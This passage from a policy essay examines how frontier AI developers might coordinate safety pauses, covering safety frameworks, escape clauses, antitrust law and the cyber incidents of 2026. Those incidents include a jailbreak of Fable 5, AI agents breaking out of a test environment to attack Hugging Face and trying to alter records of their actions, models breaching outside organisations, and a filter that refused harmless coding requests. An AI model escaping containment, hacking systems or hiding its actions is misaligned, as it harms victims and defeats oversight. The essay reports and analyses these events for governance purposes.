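- A rule for ending the precaution, so that nobody has to fear that it will become permanent or that a rival will quietly stop first.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 several developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. That September, Alaga and Schuett welcomed the announcement in *Coordinated pausing* because it explicitly mentioned dangerous capabilities, and they read it as a general promise to publish test results. But they thought it remained unclear what a developer should do if a test found a dangerous capability.

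At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that twelve companies had kept this pledge. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had signed the pledge but not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

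Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI then scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it is willing to accept from each kind of risk. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed all the scores.

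Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using solutions that were already known.

The standard was deliberately demanding, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. A company with careful practices and a short document would score badly. Companies also sometimes do less than they promise. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on cyber capability in xAI's draft framework, and xAI removed those limits from the final version, which it published a month later.

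### What would make a developer stop

Under most of these frameworks, a public warning would require very little of the developer, because the triggers mainly concern what the developer's own models can do. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes in external risks, such as attackers becoming more skilled, which is the kind of news a public warning contains. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it also considers what it calls "model independent information".

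The frameworks mention rivals' conduct mostly as a reason to do less. The table gives the operative words that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025.

| Developer | When it would stop | What could weaken the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | It would pause training of more capable models if it lacked the required safeguards | If another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
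| **OpenAI** | It would "halt further development" at critical levels of capability | It may judge its safeguards against competitors' practices |
| **Google DeepMind** | It scored 25% or less for its commitment to stop | Its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| **Meta** | It would stop development if its safeguards failed | The model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| **xAI** | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | The risk must be "material and unjustifiable" |

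Meta's wording can have the same effect as an explicit clause about rivals, because once a competitor has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't mention rivals, and the company could use it to tighten or relax its measures, so a competitor reading it can't predict which the company would do.

Anthropic's promise has since become weaker. According to Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 26 May Anthropic had reached version 3.3. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.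 So the company with the highest score in 2025 had dropped its firmest promise a few months before the cyber warnings of that summer. (The 34% is for version 2.2, so it doesn't reflect the change.)

Developers can respond to a rival's discovery only if they hear about it. Anthropic scored 77% for openness about test results, which covers telling governments and the public. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. Anthropic had promised to notify an authority when a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind said only that it was "aiming" to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety. OpenAI had not committed to alerting anyone if a model reached its critical level. Microsoft seemed to share a good deal about its safeguards with rivals through the industry's Frontier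 Model Forum.

A California law, SB-53, now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with the revenue a developer could lose by pausing, which Alaga and Schuett estimate could be millions or even billions of dollars. Because developers write their own frameworks, the fine also gives them a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

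### The case for and against escape clauses

An escape clause releases a developer from its commitment in certain circumstances, most often when a rival goes ahead. The main argument for one is that no developer should have to take a loss alone. In the two-developer example, a developer that kept its promise while its rival continued would lose money without reducing the danger. Few companies would sign a promise that might require this, and fewer would keep it. With an escape clause, a cautious developer can commit before it knows what the others will do.

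Anthropic gave a similar justification in its old policy, arguing that if others already had the capability without safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is plausible for a hacking tool that criminals can get from the rival anyway, but much less so for a developer's loss of control over its own system, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger. A clause that applied only to dangers like the hacking tool would give up much less safety.

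As the two-developer example showed, the main argument against escape clauses is that each developer may wait for the other to go first.

Mistakes make this worse. Suppose a developer has four rivals and, for each one, a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rival has gone ahead. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 19%. After such an error, the developer releases its model, which gives the others a real reason to use their own clauses.

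Standards can also weaken gradually. If each company measures its safeguards against its competitors', a company that cuts its own gives the others a reason to do the same. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening. They also note that companies have often revised their frameworks without explaining the changes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision made a framework stronger or weaker.

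Careful drafting could solve some of these problems. The clause could apply only after an outside tester had confirmed that the rival went ahead. It could let the developer relax its safeguards only to the rival's level, and require it to restore them when the rival did. The developer could also promise to strengthen its safeguards when others strengthen theirs. Mengesha regards Anthropic's old clause as the right kind of mechanism because it was public and conditional, but points out that it only ever relaxed the company's obligations.

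OpenAI promises in its Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Felstead (2025) observes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be. OpenAI can therefore decide for itself whether the condition has been met.

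### Coordinated pausing

Three proposals try to connect one developer's promise to another's. The oldest is the one by Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
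3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the failed model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The pausing scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who makes developers comply. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, and outsiders rely on whistleblowers to learn if a developer hasn't paused. This version could start at once, but a single company that kept working might cause severe harm. In the second, developers sign a contract with penalties, although a rich company might prefer to pay and continue. In the third, all developers hire the same auditor, which runs the same tests on everyone's models and decides when work may resume.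 In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator enforces both.

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing. In the nearer term, they favour the shared auditor, which they think comes close to the best balance between what would work and what developers might accept. The auditor could check compliance because it would have some access to the models, and its tests would be more consistent than those of several companies. But developers would have to let it make decisions that could cost them billions.

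Commitments to pause leave the hardest parts open, including how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. Competitors could dispute both. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back the others, and if several auditors were involved, a developer that was behind might do the same to catch up. Developers whose models passed would want to resume before the one whose model failed. A company that kept improving its methods on small models during the pause could make a sudden leap afterwards.

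A regulator could carry out the third step by issuing a public warning, which would inform every developer of the failed test at the same time. Developers would then not have to take a competitor's word that its model was dangerous.

### A registry of responses

In Mengesha's registry of dated response plans, each participating developer or government agency would choose its own trigger and action. An independent panel would write the scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control without becoming any more capable. Participants would also state what resources they had set aside, and the public authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

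This could expose the main weakness of escape clauses. If one developer files a plan to delay its release once its rival does, and the rival files the same plan, reviewers can see before any crisis that neither would go first. The authority could then ask both to delay on the day it issues a public warning. (Mengesha doesn't discuss this case, but the registry seems well suited to it.)

The registry could also require each participant to post a bond, which it would lose if its declared trigger occurred and it did nothing. Developers with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. A developer could largely avoid the risk of losing its bond by declaring a trigger that would almost never occur, so reviewers would have to judge the plans as well as collect them.

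Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vague plans preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. He also thinks transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. That seems most likely when developers already want to act together and lack only confidence in each other. If a developer can profit by cheating, it gains even more from knowing exactly when its rivals will stop.

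### A two-layer warning system

Mehta borrows from the rules that governments introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks to hold more capital when they take greater risks. In Mehta's system, a developer that uses a more dangerous model internally would need stronger safeguards. The system starts with internal use because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and regulation mostly doesn't cover that use.

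In the first layer, company testers, independent researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities, loss of control, security breaches and hidden flaws to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass these reports to working groups that had already planned their immediate responses, such as cutting a model off from a network. It would also watch for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating two developers' safeguards within a short period.

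The second layer sets the safeguards. It uses three measures:

- Effective compute-at-risk, a rough measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It equals the model's effective training compute multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. Each compares the model with the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry.
- Cumulative red-team hours, the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, adjusted for their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as one hour, and an hour through its ordinary interface counts as 0.2.
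- An alignment robustness score from 0 to 1, which shows how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

For example, if fully independent testers spend 1,000 hours on a model through its ordinary interface, those hours add only 200 to the model's testing total. Little testing, a low robustness score or high compute-at-risk would each lead to more safeguards, such as tighter network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits. A dangerous test result could also lead to tighter controls immediately.

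Because compute-at-risk depends on how a model compares with the rest of the industry, a rival's progress can relax a developer's own obligations, much as an escape clause would. Suppose a model has half the autonomy of the leading system and 40% of the reach of the most widely deployed one. Its compute-at-risk is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of its training compute. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's autonomy factor falls to 0.25 and its compute-at-risk falls to 10%. The model is as dangerous as before, but its developer may need fewer safeguards.

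Mehta also describes a second mechanism with the opposite effect. The coordinator would consider tightening everyone's requirements when capabilities across the industry advance faster, and could relax them when progress slows. This lets the precaution end without relying on one developer's judgement. But slower progress doesn't make existing models safe, so it is a weaker reason for relaxing safeguards than passing a demanding test.

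The system would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests that two US Commerce Department offices, CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, coordinate it, but neither has the authority to demand reports. He also warns that companies would try to game the measures, as banks did with theirs, and that a government could use the reports for surveillance or to punish developers it disliked.

The next table compares the three proposals on the five things that a rival would need.

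| | Coordinated pausing | Registry of responses | Two-layer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A failed test, with the pass mark undecided | Chosen by each participant | Test results and the three measures |
| **Action** | Pause work on similar models | Chosen by each participant | Isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment, more audits |
| **Check** | Whistleblowers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Reviews of the plans, and drills | Audits of what developers report |
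| **Cost of breach** | From bad publicity to fines | A lost bond or lost privileges | Penalties for false reports, once there is a law |
| **End** | A safety threshold | No rule | Controls ease as progress slows |

Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor comes closest to meeting all five needs, but it requires the most from developers. The registry requires the least and could start soonest. Because each participant chooses its own trigger, a regulator could also use the registry to learn whether developers would accept a public warning as a trigger.

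### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law may stop two developers from agreeing to pause, though it lets either one pause alone. The Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

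Felstead concludes that antitrust law probably allows rivals to test each other's models, report accidents to each other and do joint safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Under a 1993 law, courts can't treat joint research contracts as automatically illegal and must weigh their effects on competition. Companies that notify the government of such a contract can limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. A 2015 law exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Rivals still have to avoid sharing prices or release dates.

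A joint delay carries more antitrust risk than sharing a fix for a security flaw because it restricts output, leaving customers with less to buy. Companies that share a fix can still sell as much as before and compete for every customer. In the two-developer example, an agreement to delay works because it stops each developer from taking the other's business, and antitrust law protects that competition. Alaga and Schuett warn that even if the delay makes the world safer, American courts may reject a defence based on the public benefit of an agreement that harms competition.

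Felstead applies the law to their four versions of a pause. A developer that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because there is no agreement. Developers that sign a contract to pause run a considerable risk that it will be automatically held illegal, and the 1993 law probably doesn't protect them, because it excludes restrictions on output. A pause that the law requires is legally safe.

Alaga and Schuett think the version with a shared auditor is the most promising in the near term, but its legality is uncertain. They hoped that separate agreements with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they said they weren't antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's sales. Independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.

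A government request falls between a voluntary pause and a legal requirement. If officials ask every developer to delay and each decides alone, the developers have no agreement with one another, and the request helps explain why they acted at the same time. If they discuss the request with one another and settle on a common date, they may have made an agreement, and a request doesn't protect them as a legal requirement would. According to Felstead, even formal guidance from the antitrust agencies gives only partial protection, because private companies and individuals can still sue and a later administration may change its priorities.

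European law has a similar prohibition, and cooperation on a worthy technology can turn into a violation. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that carmakers worked together on reducing emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed on a safety standard and promised not to exceed it.

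### The argument over an exemption in 2026

The US antitrust agencies adopted guidelines for cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, the agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had not issued one when the article was written.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development and wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulation together, because he feared they wanted to keep new competitors out (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).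 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because talking about safety carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a pace of development. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity supports sharing technical information about threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover how fast companies develop models or when they release them. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance, and a developer can already ask for a business review letter, which states how the department would respond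 to a specific plan.

Lawyers disagreed about whether antitrust law would allow a joint slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warned that it could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing laws protect it only in part. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law permits restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the developers had hurt their case by talking about slowing down, and that they should have proposed common safety procedures and let any delay follow from those.

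By October, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They were still waiting for a clear answer in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was enough or developers needed clearer guidance. By then, a lawsuit had alleged that leading developers coordinated to slow the technology down, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

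Until the law is clearer, developers are probably safest if each publishes its own commitment, without discussing it with rivals, and names an official warning as the trigger. All of them could then act on the same day without any agreement. But a developer that wants reassurance will be tempted to add that it will act only if the others do. Promises that depend more closely on one another give each developer more reassurance, but they also make it easier for a plaintiff to argue that together they amount to an agreement.

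## The cyber warnings of summer 2026

On 22 June 2026, the NSA published a statement in which the heads of the five cyber agencies wrote of frontier AI's effect on attack and defence that "the timeline is not years, it is months". A developer that had promised to act on an official warning would have had to decide that day whether the statement met its condition. By the end of August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had halted some of their work. The warning is only one possible explanation, because the US government had issued an order to Anthropic before the warning, and both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems.

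### What the agencies asked for

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) listed the intended readers of its copy of the statement as small and medium businesses, large organisations and infrastructure, and government. A frontier developer is also a large organisation, but the agencies addressed it mainly as a potential target of cyberattacks. They asked readers to upgrade their defences, but did not ask developers to delay, restrict or test a model.

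The warnings also gave developers little reason to think that holding back would achieve much. The agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year even though developers were trying to withhold them, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. If they were right, a developer that restricted its model could only delay the spread of these abilities. A delay of a few months may greatly help a hospital that is replacing old systems, but the developer loses sales by providing it.

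In the threshold experiments, groups cooperated when they knew how much precaution was enough. The agencies told developers roughly when the danger would arrive, but not what would be enough to reduce it. There is no record of any developer changing its plans because of the statement. This is weak evidence against public warnings in general, since the agencies hadn't asked developers to change anything.

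### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

When the agencies published their warning, Anthropic's newest model had been offline for ten days. The company had released two versions of it on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

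On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that if one narrow bypass were generally enough to require withdrawing a model, almost all new releases by all frontier developers would stop. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

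If those tests were right, the order did almost nothing to reduce the danger, because attackers could use another company's model. In that case, Anthropic was in the position each developer fears in the two-developer example, bearing the burden of a precaution while its rivals carried on as before. But Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from that conclusion, and the government never published its own evidence. Anthropic also reported that testers at CAISI, part of the department that had issued the order, considered Anthropic's safeguards extremely strong, both before and after the company improved them.

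The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse at coding and at basic biology questions when it came back. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for tests.

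### Whether rivals changed anything

No rival is known to have withdrawn a model or strengthened its safeguards because of the order to Anthropic. OpenAI did limit its next release, but at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release.

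OpenAI agreed and began the limited release the next day. The company called the decision voluntary and temporary, and the best route to a wider release within weeks (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). It did not want such screening to become the "long-term default". CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, who runs the company, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July.

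Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official insisted the government had given no permission because OpenAI needed none. That was formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best model overnight, and refusing would have been a considerable risk.

From 26 June to 1 July, both companies' newest models were off general sale. The government had dealt with each company separately, and neither was holding back because the other was. The government can evidently bring about simultaneous precautions this way, though the developer it approaches first loses more. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, while its customers could still buy GPT-5.5.

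A developer would find that easier to accept if it knew its rivals would be treated the same way, but the government had published no criteria that could reassure it. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules".

The dispute did lead to some joint work. Anthropic began to draft a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

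- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Developers could use such a scale as the recognisable trigger that most of their existing promises lack. Anthropic has already said that it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the worst kind. OpenAI announced on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), that it was also working with unnamed industry partners on a common rating system.

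However, the scale favors Anthropic. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same work, which was Anthropic's argument against the order. A jailbreak also scores lower as competing models become more capable, so a rival's progress could reduce a developer's obligations, as in Mehta's system.

### The accidents in July

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers store and share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had broken out of a test environment. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging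 Face in hacking incident* reported that roughly 700 agents took part and that some tried to delete or alter the records of what they had done. Hugging Face's chief executive said he was confident that OpenAI had meant no harm. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

Anthropic learned of OpenAI's disclosure and began to check its own records on 23 July. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and by 24 July had found three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. One case involved Mythos 5, one the older Opus 4.7, and one an internal research model. Anthropic informed the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.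 *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company had searched more than 141,000 test runs.

This is the clearest case of the summer in which one developer's conduct changed another's. Anthropic had held evidence of a serious problem for about three months without noticing it, and found it within two days of looking. Kolt and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that developers report such problems to one another for this reason, but in July the information passed between developers through the news.

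On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on its own tests of Mythos 5. Its researchers had deliberately given the model internet access and removed its cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. It did not escape from its test environment, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The findings made it harder to attribute Anthropic's own three cases to the wrongly configured test environment they had started with, because a government body had now seen similar conduct when the internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discussed the institute's findings alongside the company's own, and blamed both the company's security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit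 of a narrow task.

Unlike the June warning, the institute's report concerned one named model and a specific kind of conduct, and Anthropic could check it against its own records.

### What each developer stopped

OpenAI reacted first. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the runs resume one by one. It also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework.

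Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The table covers what was public by 1 September.

| Developer | Step | When |
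|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Stopped research runs with code execution or possible internet access | Straight after the July attack, then resumed case by case |
| | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| | Stopped Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Announced on 7 August |
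| **Anthropic** | Stopped cyber evaluations | From 23 July. In-house tests stopped only briefly, and the company announced the return of external ones on 31 August |
| | Paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks. Some were still paused on 31 August |
| **Meta** | Disclosed a similar incident, but announced no pause | By 27 August |
| **Google** | Worked on the jailbreak scale, but announced no pause | From June |
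| **Microsoft** | Worked on the jailbreak scale, but announced no pause | From June |
| **xAI** | Nothing on record | |

The pauses were partial, and neither company stopped developing new models. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while it held back the largest, and Anthropic stopped using particular training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced may put it at a greater disadvantage than its two-week pause. The company estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power the model uses, and it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI will still need this extra computing power after training resumes, while a rival that monitors its models less closely can use the same amount to make them more capable.

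### Separate pauses

Nothing on record suggests that either company made its pause depend on the other's. OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause on 18 August, apparently after it ended. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, three days before Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Unless the companies talked in private, each decided when to stop and when to resume without knowing what the other was doing.

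In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's willingness to stop depends on how soon its rival will notice. The public learned of each training pause only weeks later, which would have been far too late for one company to reward the other's restraint. OpenAI did say on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra, and that week its staff talked at a security conference about slowing research down. A competitor could have learned from this that OpenAI was being careful, but not how much it had stopped or for how long.

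Each company had good reason to act alone, because containing its own agents reduces the danger whatever its rivals do, as cutting PFOA emissions did. The developer also bore some of the harm itself, through angry victims, alarmed members of Congress and possible lawsuits. A company that finds a hole in its test environments also has to stop using them while it repairs them, so companies would have taken some of these steps even without outside scrutiny.

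In February, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its policy and warned in the new text that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weak safeguards continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused anyway in the summer, but only where it could reduce the risk from its own systems without giving up much of its position. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that it supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". That sounds like a developer in an assurance game, but a developer that intended to free-ride could write the same sentence.

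### Warning, accident or earlier promise

The dates give little reason to credit the June warning for the developers' pauses. No developer announced a pause between 22 June and the Hugging Face attack in July, and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 9 July. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed the Five Eyes statement among its reasons for pausing. Anthropic did discuss the British institute's report, but it had stopped its cyber evaluations twelve days before the report came out.

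OpenAI's second reason, the evidence about Astra, did not come from an accident, since Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company had promised years earlier to restrain development of a model that reached the Critical level without adequate safeguards. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it stopped work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI's decision is the best evidence from that summer that an advance commitment can work.

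OpenAI had still made this promise only to itself. The company ran the tests, decided that the condition had been met, and 25 days later decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. It informed the White House voluntarily. No rival had promised to respond, and there is no record that any did.

The promise also did nothing to prevent the July attack. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were rated below that level. Anthropic likewise admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly its models might behave. Coordinated pausing and most of the other proposals in the previous section take effect only when a model fails a test. A hazard that the tests miss would trigger none of them, and developers would learn of it from an accident, as they did in July.

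### The letter of 27 August

On 27 August, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter about AI-enabled cyber attacks. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times. They wrote that such attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and that time to prepare was limited. The developers were now giving almost the same warning that the Five Eyes agencies had given in June.

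The signatories asked governments to coordinate cyber defence at local, national and international levels, share intelligence and help pay for the work. They asked technology providers to help lead the response. They said frontier developers should improve their testing and provide "responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*. They also said hospitals and infrastructure providers should be among those given the best models.

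The letter contained no sums of money and did not commit any signatory to a specific step, so a developer could sign it and change nothing without breaking a promise. Rivals could learn from it that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the danger, which was already largely known after July, but not how much either would spend or what either would give up.

The only request that relates to the July accidents is for developers to improve their testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. The rest concerns the defence of other people's systems, which rivals can easily endorse. It can even bring them business, because a hospital that depends on a frontier model for its defence is a customer. Still, if attackers will soon have these tools anyway, as the Five Eyes agencies expected, defenders probably do need them first. But OpenAI could sign the letter and restart its largest training run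 the next day without contradicting it.

The letter could have been much more useful with one more sentence, such as a promise by each developer to give a certain number of hospitals free access by the end of the year and to publish the number it had reached. Outsiders could have checked whether the developers kept that promise, and none of them would have had to slow down.

### Whether it takes a crisis

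The summer seems to support an argument that researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, made in March. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. Governments agreed on nuclear safety norms after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and on stricter banking rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08, though experts had long understood both risks. The paper says a crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for opponents to block them. It calls on governments and companies to prepare for one, because the response works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist.

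Such examples can mislead, because anyone who looks back from a successful agreement will usually find a crisis before it. The newsletter The Option Space reviewed several crises, including some that led to little. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty. Chernobyl produced two binding conventions within five months, but the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating, produced only a non-binding plan. After COVID-19, governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States.

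The review finds that international agreement was more likely when five conditions were in place:

- an existing institution that could bring countries together
- clear evidence of what had caused the harm
- harm that crossed borders
- political incentives that favoured cooperation
- a solution that was ready to use

The July accidents met few of these conditions. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agent had attacked it, and the public found out because OpenAI admitted it. Nobody knew about Anthropic's three cases for months. The known harm was limited to a few organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI had the expertise, but neither had a formal mandate to take charge after an accident, which Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for such bodies. The one condition largely met was a ready solution, since developers already knew how to isolate and monitor their models. Each developer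 could do this alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic did.

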